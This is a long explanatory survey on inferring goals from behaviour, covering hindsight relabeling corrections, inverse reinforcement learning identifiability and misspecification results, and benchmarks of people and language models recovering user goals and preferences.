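In the example, the old policy never took the risky action when asked for A, so the corrected one doesn't either. On an existing set of goal-reaching tasks, this correction improved the median result by only 3%. When the researchers made some actions or goals much more common than others, the median improvements were 149% and 62%, respectively. The original tasks may have hidden the problem because their data was fairly balanced.

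### Corrections for luck

Hindsight experience replay learns the value of each action instead of imitating successes, but it too can overvalue actions that succeeded by luck. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) proves that the method is unbiased when actions have predictable results and every goal is reachable. In the paper's counterexample, one action sends the agent to a random place and leaves it stuck there. Wherever the agent lands becomes the new goal, so the method overestimates how well the action reaches that goal, and the policy learns to choose it every time. The paper also derives unbiased methods that don't choose goals in hindsight, but their estimates are noisier.

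*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) keeps the relabeling and corrects it with weights. In the risky example, half the attempts reach the goal, but all the attempts relabeled with that goal do. Successes are therefore twice as common in the relabeled data as they should be, and failures are missing. Weights alone can't restore the failures, so *USHER* also adds goals drawn at random, which an attempt may or may not have reached. A network estimates how likely each goal is to be reached, and the weights reduce the influence of outcomes that relabeling has made too common.

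In a simulated driving task, an agent trained with hindsight experience replay learned to run red lights, while one trained with the corrected method learned to wait. When a robot had to throw a ball that wind might blow off course, the correction raised its success rate from 55% to 75%. On a physical robot, the corrected method reached 6 of 10 goals and the original reached 4, but there were too few trials to show a difference. The correction needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update.

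Another option is to learn about every goal from every attempt, as Matthews and colleagues do with their fixed list of goals. A risky attempt that misses a goal then counts as a failure for that goal, so the data includes failures as well as successes.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) changes what the label describes for policies that learn by imitation. It proves that such a policy can reliably achieve a goal only if, given the earlier events and actions, knowing that the goal was achieved provides no further information about how chance events turned out. In the risky example, the label "reached the goal" fails this test because it reveals that the gamble succeeded, but "took an action that reaches the goal half the time" passes.

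Their method, ESPER, groups trajectories so that the group doesn't help predict chance events, then labels each trajectory with its group's average result. In the example, ESPER would label every risky attempt 50% and every safe one 100%, so asking for 100% would produce the safe action. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, a policy trained with ESPER won 81% of games, compared with 57% for one trained on actual results. Increasing the second policy's training data twentyfold, to 5 million steps, did not help.

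A recent method for language agents compares the probability of an action before and after the outcome is known. In the risky example, the risky action makes up 90% of attempts and 82% of successes, so its ratio is 0.91. The safe action makes up 10% of attempts and 18% of successes, so its ratio is 1.82. Each ratio equals the action's success rate divided by the average success rate, so the method correctly favors the safe action even though most successes came from the risky one.

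*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) estimates such ratios by having the agent's own model score each action twice, once with the final outcome added to the prompt. It uses the ratios to adjust the credit each action gets, then compares attempts that passed through the same situation. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this reached 96.4% success on simulated household tasks, compared with 90.9% for an earlier method that also compares such attempts. But the model's scores are only estimates of how the outcome changes an action's probability, and Chakrabarti and Indurthi caution that the ratios measure an action's relevance to the outcome, not whether the action caused it.

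## Can behavior alone reveal the goal behind it?

Behavior alone cannot reveal the goal behind it, because any behavior fits many goals. An observer can narrow them down only by assuming something about how the person turns goals into actions. Researchers have worked out mathematically what can be inferred under different assumptions, and how badly the inference can fail when an assumption is slightly wrong. Many of these limits disappear when a label only has to name a goal the behavior achieved.

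### Rewards that explain everything

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied an actor who always maximizes total discounted reward. A reward function R gives each state a number, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the actor's patience.

A policy is optimal if, in every state, its action is worth at least as much as trying any other action once and then going back to the policy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives Ng and Russell's version of this condition:

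(P_observed − P_other)(I − γP_observed)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

The two P terms hold the probabilities of moving between states after the observed action and after some other action, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying the inverse by R gives the long-run value of each state.

If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any policy, because an actor with no preferences has no reason to choose one policy over another. Any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, and so is the sum of two solutions.

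Ng and Russell used two rules of thumb to choose among the reward functions that fit the behavior. They preferred rewards that made the observed action much better than the next best one, and rewards that were small and limited to a few states. Nothing in the behavior shows that the reward function chosen this way is the right one. For example, someone who slightly prefers tea would make the same choices as someone who strongly prefers it.

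### Differences that never show

A noisily rational actor reveals more, because how often it picks a worse option indicates how much worse that option is. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that two kinds of change to the reward function never affect such an actor's choices, so even an observer with unlimited data who knows β, γ and how the environment works cannot detect them.

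Potential shaping is one way to change a reward without changing the behavior it leads to. It adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward of each step, where γ is the discount factor and Φ can be any function of the state. Suppose someone walking home can go through a park, and the new reward adds 5 points for entering the park and subtracts 5 for leaving it. Ignoring discounting, every route home has the same total as before, so the walker's choices don't change. An observer can't tell whether the walker likes arriving in the park and dislikes leaving it, or is indifferent to both.

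The other change involves chance. Suppose pressing a button releases a red ball or a blue ball with equal probability. A reward of 10 for red and 0 for blue has the same average as the reverse. An actor who maximizes the average would press the button equally often in both cases, so an observer can't tell which color the actor wants.

These ambiguities are harmless if a developer only wants the best policy for the same environment, since the same actions are optimal under every reward function that fits the behavior. They matter when the environment changes. If the button starts to release red 90% of the time, pressing it is worth 9 under one reward function and 1 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that when actions have different effects in the new environment, the old behavior may put no limit on which actions are optimal under the inferred reward. This result depends on letting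 the reward vary with an action's outcome, as it does for the button.

Observing the same person in several environments helps reveal their goal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an observer can recover a noisily rational actor's reward up to a constant from behavior under two different discount rates or in sufficiently different environments. In the button example, watching the person use the 90% button would show which color they want.

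### A planner and a reward

All these results assume that the observer knows how the actor makes choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases, mistakes and limits of foresight. An observer sees only the policy, p(R), and any reward function can explain it, because some planner produces that policy whatever the reward.

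Suppose a drinks machine offers tea, coffee and water, and someone always presses the button for tea. The table gives four of the possible explanations.

| Planner | Reward for tea, coffee, water | Best drink to bring this person |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1, 0, 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1, 0, 0 | Coffee or water |
| Indifferent: presses tea whatever the reward | 0, 0, 0 | Any |
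| Rational, but wrongly believes the coffee has run out | 1, 2, 0 | Coffee |

Watching the person press the button another thousand times wouldn't help, because all four explanations predict tea every time.

An assistant that infers the wrong goal could bring a person the worst of three drinks instead of the best. If rewards range from −1 to 1, the largest possible loss is 2, from bringing a drink worth −1 when another was worth 1. If the assistant can't rule out any reward function, always bringing tea risks that loss. Choosing a drink at random reduces the worst expected loss to 4/3, which occurs when one drink is worth 1 and the others −1. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, in general, no strategy can guarantee a loss of less than half the worst possible one.

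Preferring the simplest explanation can't distinguish someone who wants tea from someone who hates it, because the two explanations are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits the behavior must contain enough information to reproduce it, so its program can't be much shorter than one that describes the behavior directly. The indifferent pair's program is hardly any longer than that, since its planner is the behavior itself. The rational pair needs only an extra rule that gives 1 point for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the anti-rational pair adds two minus signs to the rational pair's program.

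In this example, the rational pair is also the sensible explanation, but the same construction can give a poor explanation of longer behavior. Suppose the person walks to a broken machine, then goes back to one that works. The rule gives points for every step, including the wasted ones, so under this explanation the person never makes a mistake. A realistic explanation would separate what the person wanted from what went wrong, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such an explanation requires a longer program.

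### Testing the premises

The argument assumes that behavior is the only evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann already give the observer perfect knowledge of what the person would do in every situation, so more recordings can't help, but evidence about how the person decides might. In their poker example, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, someone who knew what its variables stood for could read the code to see whether the decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner.

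It also allows any planner, however strange. Nobody skillfully pursues whatever they like least, so it seems reasonable to reject the anti-rational explanation. That judgment relies on knowledge about people that doesn't come from the tea drinker's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call such knowledge a normative assumption. They conclude that observers need some normative assumptions, not that inference is hopeless. People often agree about each other's motives, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions.

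The result also depends on how one measures simplicity. It requires a programming language in which basic operations, such as finding the largest of several numbers, are short. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair was a single character, but they would already have to know the correct pair. Accounting for the program's running time doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three simple explanations, but probably not others that divide the complexity more evenly.

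The least certain step is the claim that a realistic explanation is more complex than the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture, based on how detailed human biases are. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't identify the goal, because an explanation that reverses every reward and treats the person as anti-rational would account for the same behavior and be about as simple as the realistic one.

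### When the model of the actor is slightly wrong

Real people never exactly match the planner an observer assumes. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which mismatches are harmless. If the observer assumes perfect choices, no mismatch is harmless. If the observer assumes noisy rationality, they can still identify the best policy when the person departs from the formula, as long as the best actions remain the most likely ones. To rank all policies correctly, the observer can be wrong only about β, which sets how noisy the choices are.

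In the café example, changing β changed the most likely goal because the observer saw only one visit and compared three goals whose values were fixed. Skalse and Abate instead assume unlimited data and let the rewards take any values, so a wrong β stretches or shrinks all the inferred values without changing their order.

Research has found that, under all the standard models of behavior, assuming the wrong discount factor or misunderstanding how the environment works can lead to wrong conclusions about what a person wants. For example, suppose someone values meal A at 6 and meal B at 10, but A is available now and B is two steps away. With a discount factor of 0.6, B is worth 10 × 0.6² = 3.6 now, so the person usually takes A. Suppose an observer knows the value of A and correctly infers B's present value of 3.6 from how often the person chooses each meal. If the observer assumes a discount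 factor of 0.9, they would calculate B's full value as 3.6 / 0.9² ≈ 4.4 and conclude that the person likes A better, when the person actually prefers B but is impatient.

*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a similar error in simulation. A shortsighted actor took a small reward nearby because it couldn't see a larger one farther away, and an observer who assumed noisy rationality inferred that the small reward was nearly as good as the larger one. Across the simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality hurt reward inference much more than the irrationality itself, which sometimes made the reward easier to infer.

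Skalse and Abate's 2022 test counts any change in the ranking of policies, however small, as a failure. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they instead measured the distance between the true and inferred rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way. They concluded that a very mild mismatch can cause very large errors.

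Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also found a bad worst case. For any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, they could construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes in every situation, but whose reward the observer infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. In their example, people with one particular reward are a billion times as likely as the observer assumes to choose actions in a tiny range around the observed one. The range is so narrow that their overall behavior hardly changes. But a real person's biases are unlikely to line up with an observer's data in this way.

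Hong and colleagues also identified a condition under which errors stay small:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of the person

Hong and colleagues measure the error in the model of the person's behavior by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of the person's actions with the predicted ones. Halving this error halves the upper bound on the average error in the inferred reward. The constant c in the bound is larger when the evidence falls off more steeply around the best-fitting reward. The bound requires, roughly, that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this condition.

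Even when the condition holds, the guarantee can be too loose to help. For a wrong discount rate, they prove that the model's error is at most

2 × number of actions × largest reward × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

With four actions, rewards of up to 1 and discount rates of 0.95 and 0.99, this limit is 640, which is far too high to guarantee an accurate reward.

Their experiments were more encouraging. When simulated actors were shortsighted or underestimated the role of chance, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also trained a policy to imitate ten people playing Lunar Lander, then inferred where that policy was trying to land. The inferred location became more accurate as they changed the assumed model from a near-perfect player to the imitation of the human players. However, they had to infer only one number, and the improved models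 already contained part of the behavior they were used to explain.

Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues measure errors in the reward. Doubling every reward doesn't change what a person prefers, but it can count as a large error. Two sets of tiny rewards with opposite signs count as nearly equal, although they rank everything in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues also assume that exactly one reward function fits best, which is rarely true.

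Part of the disagreement comes from how many reward functions the observer considers. Skalse and Abate point out that if the observer knows that only one event in the environment carries any reward, a wrong discount rate no longer affects which policies are best. Inferring which of a few tasks a user is attempting is closer to this case than inferring everything the user values.

### Where the assumptions can come from

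One way to estimate people's beliefs is to observe their behavior on tasks with known goals, as Reddy and colleagues did with Lunar Lander players. A single task usually isn't enough, because any behavior would fit the belief that every action leads straight to the target. The researchers therefore gave the players nine landing sites, and found that they acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did.

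Nobody can observe the players' beliefs directly, so Reddy and colleagues tested whether the estimates were useful. A program predicted where a player expected each action to take the spacecraft, then chose the action that would take it there. With this help, the players crashed less and landed successfully more often. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

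This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because it assumes that the players were trying to land where they were told. That modest assumption makes a large difference. In a simulation, a method that estimated beliefs and rewards together from the same behavior did much worse than one that first learned the beliefs from known tasks. Learning unspecified biases is harder. Hong and colleagues cite Shah and others, who tried in 2019 to learn them from similar tasks and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge.

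Language models are another source of assumptions, because they learn from text in which people constantly explain one another's behavior. If a world chess champion makes a weak move against a computer with $700,000 at stake, almost anyone would call it a mistake. The same move against the champion's young daughter may be deliberate. The board looks the same in both cases, but a model can use what people have written about prize money and playing with children to distinguish them. Even GPT-3 gave sensible answers about cases like these.

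Relabelers and backward models rely on such assumptions whenever they infer an intention. A relabeler shown the tea drinker is unlikely to suggest that the person hates tea, because people rarely explain behavior that way. The impossibility result still holds, because the training text supplies the information missing from the recording. The model may therefore repeat common misjudgments, and its description of a goal may be too vague to settle unfamiliar cases.

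Another response is to replace noisy rationality with a richer model of human choice. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list models of people who avoid risk or are most impatient over short delays, but they expect no model ever to be completely accurate. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a broader case for richer models and questions whether a reward function can represent human values at all. If someone's values can't all be compared on one scale, even a perfect account of how they plan wouldn't reveal a single correct reward function.

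### When an achieved goal is enough

Skalse and Abate note that a reward inferred only for imitation doesn't need to match the person's intentions, as long as it helps the learner. The same applies to most uses of hindsight relabeling and back-translation.

"Get a cup of tea" is a correct label for the drinks machine recording under all four explanations in the table, because the person got tea in every case. Checking the label requires an accurate record of what happened, but not a planner, a discount rate or a value for β, so errors in those three can't make it false. If the recording ends when the person presses the button, it can't confirm the label, because the machine may have been empty.

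A recording of someone pressing the left button on a machine and getting tea can be accurately labeled either "get a cup of tea" or "press the left button". A policy that learns to press the left button when asked for tea will fail if someone rearranges the buttons. Recordings from machines with different layouts would separate the two goals, much as observing a person in several environments narrows down what reward they could be pursuing.

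Choosing between accurate labels still takes some knowledge of people, but mainly of what they tend to ask for. Knowing what a specific person wants is more important when an assistant acts for that person, as in the case of the full sushi restaurant.

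## How accurately do models recover goals?

To measure how well a model recovers goals, researchers usually give someone a task, record the attempt and have the model infer the task from the recording. Given screen recordings, models from 2024 recovered the goal about half the time, while people did so about four times in five. Models from 2026 can infer some preferences much more reliably, at least when they receive a written log of actions rather than video.

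### What counts as correct

Two descriptions of the same goal rarely use the same words, so a test needs a rule for when they match. Berkovitch and colleagues use the rule from the sushi example, which requires that any reasonable way of carrying out either task, not just the recorded one, also carries out the other. Suppose a user wanted the cheapest flight to London and bought one for $450. "Book a flight to London for under $500" fits the recording but doesn't match the goal, because on another day the cheapest flight might cost $600. "Find a large dining table" matches "find a dining table for 10–12 people" if the website classes tables of that size as large.

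Human judges apply this rule fairly consistently. When three of the researchers judged the same examples, their agreement was between 0.77 and 0.91 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o's agreement with the human judges was only 0.48, so the human verdicts are the better evidence.

BiFact, a newer measure, gives partial credit. A language model breaks the true goal and the inferred goal into single facts and compares them. Precision is the share of inferred facts that belong to the true goal, recall is the share of true facts that the inferred goal includes, and F1 combines the two:

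F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, the goal "book a flight to Los Angeles on Friday" contains three facts. If a model infers "book the cheapest flight to Los Angeles", it recovers two of them, misses the day and adds a fact about price. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67, but the two descriptions don't match even partially. An F1 of 0.67 therefore doesn't mean a model recovers two goals in three.

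### People and models on screen recordings

Berkovitch and colleagues used recordings from Mind2Web and from Android in the Zoo, a collection of phone tasks. Two language-processing specialists who didn't know the datasets wrote down the most likely goal for each of 50 recordings per dataset. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same for larger samples, and an annotator judged 100 of each model's answers for each dataset.

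| Who inferred the goal | Type of recording | Recording achieves the inferred goal | Partial match | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Web | 100% | 13% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | Web | 86% | 42% | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Web | 87% | 22% | 58% |
| People | Android | 100% | 22% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | Android | 78% | 19% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Android | 88% | 26% | 57% |

On the Android recordings, the two annotators matched each other 94% of the time but matched the true goal only 76% of the time. They often made the same reasonable mistake. For example, if the task was to turn on WiFi and it was already on, the recording showed only someone opening the WiFi settings, so the annotators inferred that the user wanted to view the settings. Agreement between annotators can therefore overstate their accuracy.

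The human scores aren't a strict upper limit either. A model that had learned which tasks a dataset's creators tend to assign would have a better prior than the two annotators, and could outscore them on ambiguous recordings.

The test was easier than inferring goals from ordinary computer use. Berkovitch and colleagues assumed that every attempt had succeeded and excluded examples where it hadn't or where the recording was unusable. This removed 17% of the Android examples and about 5% of the web ones. In some recordings, the user also typed a search query that stated the goal. Shopping goals were harder for both people and models to infer, because a recording shows which item someone chose but often not why.

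### Where the facts get lost

*Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern et al., 2025) tries to infer goals with models small enough to run on a phone, which would let users keep their screenshots private. Small models miss details when they interpret a whole recording at once, so the paper divides the work into two stages.

In the first stage, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B summarizes each action separately, using the actions just before and after it as context. Each summary lists the relevant details on the screen and what the user did. The model tends to speculate about the user's intent, so the prompt gives it a separate field for that, which the researchers delete. In the second stage, a fine-tuned copy of the model reads all the summaries and writes the goal. The table shows BiFact scores on Mind2Web.

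| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, step-by-step reasoning | 0.758 | 0.647 | 0.659 |
| Small model, trained on whole recordings | 0.676 | 0.671 | 0.653 |
| Small model, two stages | 0.814 | 0.746 | 0.752 |
| Two stages, training goals left unedited | 0.756 | 0.773 | 0.738 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, step-by-step reasoning | 0.773 | 0.745 | 0.730 |

(The F1 scores are lower than the formula gives for the precision and recall beside them, presumably because the researchers calculated F1 for each recording before averaging.)

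The two-stage method clearly improved the small model. Its lead over the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro is less certain, because scoring the same answers again changes the result by about 0.016. When a different model did the scoring, the lead was wider, at 0.794 to 0.746. On AndroidControl, a collection of phone tasks, both scored about 0.63. But the stated goals in that collection are unreliable, and experts who checked 100 of them against the recordings changed about 30%. Both methods scored at least 0.70 against the experts' versions.

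Both stages lost information. On Mind2Web, the summaries left out 16% of the facts in the true goals, and the second stage dropped 18% of those that remained. About 8% of the facts in the final descriptions appeared in none of the summaries, so the second stage had invented them. The other facts came from the summaries, but 20% of them weren't part of the true goal. Some of these were misreadings of the screen, and others were irrelevant to what the user wanted.

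The second stage had invented details more often in early experiments, and Cohen and colleagues traced this to its training data. They were training it to turn summaries into the original task descriptions, which often contained details that the summaries lacked. For example, if the task was to book a table for four in Boston but the summaries never mention the number of people, training on this example teaches the model to supply a number without evidence.

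The researchers fixed this by using a language model to remove unsupported details from the training goals. Without that step, precision fell from 0.814 to 0.756 but recall rose from 0.746 to 0.773, so F1 barely changed. Recall may have risen because some invented details happened to be right. The same problem could affect any backward model that learns from real instructions, because people often ask for things that leave no trace in the result.

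### Inferring goals in a household

MMToM-QA tests whether a model can infer a person's goal while they are still searching an apartment for an object, whereas a screen recording usually ends with the user getting what they wanted. The model reads a description of the apartment and the person's movements, then chooses the more likely of two goals. People answered 74% of these questions correctly, while GPT-4 answered 34%, which is worse than guessing.

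*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) improved GPT-4's score to 67.5% by making it follow the steps of inverse planning. In the paper's method, LAIP, a language model supplies the candidate goals or preferences, their priors, and the likelihood of each action given what the person can see. A program then applies Bayes' rule.

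A simpler experiment shows why this helps. Someone walks past an open Chinese restaurant toward a Japanese one, finds it closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. The route suggests that they like Japanese food best and Chinese food second. Given 20 possible explanations, LAIP with GPT-4o assigned this one a probability of 48%. GPT-4o alone assigned it 1%, less than the 5% it would get if all 20 were equally likely. Two other prompting methods grew more confident that the person preferred Chinese food, which they ate only because the Japanese restaurant was closed.

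Having a program do the arithmetic helped weaker models most. Gelpí and colleagues tested seven models on ten such routes and compared their answers with exact Bayesian calculations. All seven models' answers correlated with the exact ones when a program applied Bayes' rule, but only three models' answers did when the models applied it themselves.

The average on MMToM-QA hides large differences between types of question.

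| Type of goal question | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with LAIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person has a true belief | 85.8% | 48.0% | 78.4% |
| Person has a false belief | 76.7% | 42.7% | 46.6% |
| Person's belief has just changed | 65.0% | 2.7% | 80.4% |
| Question involves future actions | 68.3% | 42.7% | 64.3% |
| All | 74.0% | 34.0% | 67.5% |

GPT-4's score of 2.7% is too low to come from guessing, so it must have consistently drawn the wrong conclusion. LAIP corrected this and did better than guessing overall, but not when the person was mistaken about where something was. A mistaken person searches in places that make little sense for their goal, so an observer has to infer both the goal and the mistake.

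Stronger reasoning models didn't close the gap. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o1 on a version of MMToM-QA that replaced the names of objects and rooms with letters, because some objects were in odd places, such as a remote control in a fridge. o1 correctly answered about 95% of questions about the person's beliefs but only about 60% of those about goals. Letting it reason for longer made little difference. The letters may have made the goal questions harder, since a model can't use common sense about where people look for "object E", but o1 could still work out what the person believed.

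### What 2026 models infer about preferences

The tests described so far used models from 2024 and early 2025, which are well behind current ones. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang et al., 2025) introduced the Preference-based Planning benchmark, and its 2026 update tests GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and other recent models. A model sees three recordings of someone doing chores in simulated homes. It then has to follow a vague instruction, such as "prepare an apple", in a new home the way that person would.

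The main experiments cover preferences about where things go or how to handle them, such as keeping perishables in the fridge, and preferences about the order of tasks, such as cleaning surfaces before putting things on them. The table shows how often each model correctly named the preference, with and without the three recordings.

| Model | Input | Placement and handling, with recordings | Without | Order of tasks, with recordings | Without |
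|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Action log | 92.5% | 82.0% | 78.0% | 18.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Action log | 89.9% | 82.5% | 76.9% | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | Action log | 91.3% | 83.6% | 76.5% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Video | 63.3% | 31.9% | 52.1% | 14.3% |

GPT-5.5 correctly predicts 82% of the placement and handling preferences from common sense alone, and recordings of the person add only about 10 points. Common sense helps little in predicting the order in which a person does chores, and there the recordings add 59 points. The chore-order result is much stronger evidence that the model can infer a preference from behavior.

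Gemini probably scored lower because video is difficult to interpret, although no model in this table received both kinds of input. The log lists every action and object correctly, which real recordings of a home would not do.

Xu and colleagues also compared each model's plan with the correct one by counting the steps they would have to insert, delete or replace to make the two match. The table gives the averages for GPT-5.5.

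| How GPT-5.5 gets the preference | Placement and handling (about 16 steps) | Order of tasks (about 36 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Plans directly from the recordings | 6.1 | 21.9 |
| Infers the preference, writes it down, then plans | 2.4 | 12.5 |
| Receives the correct preference | 0.1 | 9.8 |

When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the correct placement or handling preference, its plans were almost perfect. When it had to plan directly from the recordings, it got more than a third of a typical plan wrong. They conclude that the main difficulty is inferring preferences rather than planning.

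The results support this for placement and handling. The support is less clear for the order of tasks, where GPT-5.5 still made about 10 errors per plan after being told the preference. Much of the remaining difference disappeared when GPT-5.5 first wrote down what it had inferred. So it can often infer the preference, but doesn't reliably use it unless it has to state it first.

*Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (Kim, Kovach and colleagues, 2026) tests a more exact kind of inference, using a simulated customer who divides money between two investments, only one of which will pay out. Two numbers define the customer's preferences, one for risk aversion and one for disappointment aversion. Disappointment aversion is the extra weight the customer gives to the worse outcome. For example, the customer might treat two equally likely outcomes as if the worse one had a 60% chance.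 GPT-5, Gemini and Claude saw up to 125 of the customer's past choices, then recommended how to divide the money at new prices.

Recommendations generally improved as the models saw more choices, but the models differed in which preferences they learned well. GPT-5 learned risk aversion much better than disappointment aversion, so it could give advice that suited a customer's general caution and still underestimate how much they disliked disappointment. Gemini did best with customers who strongly disliked disappointment, and Claude did well across the widest range of customers. The test was close to the easiest case for inverse planning because the simulated customers always made their best choice.

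### An achieved goal is easier to find than an intended one

Annotators rated about 97% of AgentHER's labels for failed web tasks as valid, while models matched only 44–59% of the goals in Berkovitch and colleagues' screen recordings. These figures measure different things: AgentHER's annotators checked whether the agent had achieved the new goal, while Berkovitch and colleagues checked whether the inferred goal was the one the user had in mind.

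In their study, the recordings achieved 78–88% of the goals that the models inferred, but only 44–59% of the same goals matched the true goal. A relabeler can use any goal that a recording achieves, as long as it makes a sensible request, but a model that is trying to recover intent has to identify the intended goal.

Filtering can also raise a relabeler's precision. AgentHER discards labels that its judge models reject, while the models in the screen-recording study had to answer every time. But this kind of filter can't do much to make labels match the intended goal. If a perfect judge had discarded every inferred goal that the recording didn't achieve, all the remaining descriptions would be valid labels, but only 51–76% of them would match the intended goal, depending on the model and dataset. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on web recordings, the match rate would rise from 58% to 67%.

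When an attempt fails, a valid label can't match the original goal, because a valid label describes a goal the agent achieved. A relabeler could therefore have perfect precision on failed attempts without ever recovering what the agent was trying to do.

Looser standards also produce high scores. In *FC-MIR* (Yang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), four experts judged whether the intents a model inferred from 30 phone recordings were reasonable and relevant, and gave them 90% of the available points on average. But an inferred intent can be reasonable and still wrong, as when the annotators guessed that a user who needed 12-inch wheels wanted the cheapest truck.

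### Failed, mixed and changing goals

The studies of screen recordings mostly use successful attempts, so they provide little evidence about failed ones. A failure can be harder to interpret because the outcome may point to the wrong goal, as it did with the hockey player who missed the net. Researchers could test this with AgentHER's 3,000 failed web attempts. Each comes with its original request, so they could hide the request and ask a model to infer it.

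People also do several things in one session, and they choose their own tasks. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding et al., 2026) used phone recordings from 90 people, who wrote down what they were doing whenever the software detected that they had switched apps. A model had to divide a series of actions by goal and describe each goal. GPT-4o found the right start and end for 20% of the goals and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 69%. Two smaller models found them all after training on such data. These boundaries may have been easy to learn, because the software asked about goals at app switches, which are visible in the recordings.

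Describing the goals was harder. Yan and colleagues measured how similar each description was to the user's own, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The best untrained model averaged 0.32, and training raised the best average to only 0.50. The measure compares general meaning, so it can't show how many descriptions would count as a match. The tested models also date from 2024 or earlier.

Goals that change partway through are harder still to study, because someone has to record each change. In *GUIDE*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 54 novices to think aloud during open-ended work in programs such as Photoshop and Excel. A model extracted their immediate intentions from what they said, and the researchers checked the results. Other models, given the recordings without sound, reached only 44.6% accuracy in recognizing which of nine states a user was in, such as exploring options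 or being stuck, and 55.0% in predicting what help the user needed. Telling a model the user's state and intention raised its accuracy at predicting the help needed by up to 50 points.

Each question in GUIDE covers a short segment, so a model can answer correctly without noticing that the user has abandoned an earlier plan. Someone who moves a picture five times may be correcting mistakes or still deciding what they want. If they are still deciding, they may not have a settled goal for a model to recover until they stop moving the picture.

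## What systematic errors do people make when they infer goals?

People infer goals roughly as inverse planning predicts, by comparing what someone did with what they could have done instead. But they often give too much weight to the act and its result, and too little to the circumstances. These errors can affect training data because people write or check many of the labels. Some of the errors are more reasonable than they first appear, and people are surprisingly good at recognizing what someone was trying to do when a plan fails.

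### Circles in a maze

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 people short animations of a circle moving through a maze with three marked goals, and told them the circle was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. Each animation paused before the alien arrived, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

A wall stood in the alien's way, and in some mazes the wall had a gap. An alien that goes around a solid wall could be heading for goal A or goal B on the far side. But if a gap offers a shortcut to B, an alien that goes around anyway probably wants A. Participants drew this conclusion, rating A nearly twice as likely as B even when the alien's latest step fit both equally well.

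The researchers compared these ratings with four models. Three used inverse planning with noisy rationality and differed only in the kind of goal they allowed. The fourth was a simple rule that the alien wants whatever it has just moved toward. In a second experiment, new participants saw the whole path and judged what the alien's goal was at an earlier point. In a third, participants saw the alien take several routes and predicted its route from a new starting point. The table gives each model's correlation with people's judgments, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

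| Model | Judging during the movement | Looking back | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

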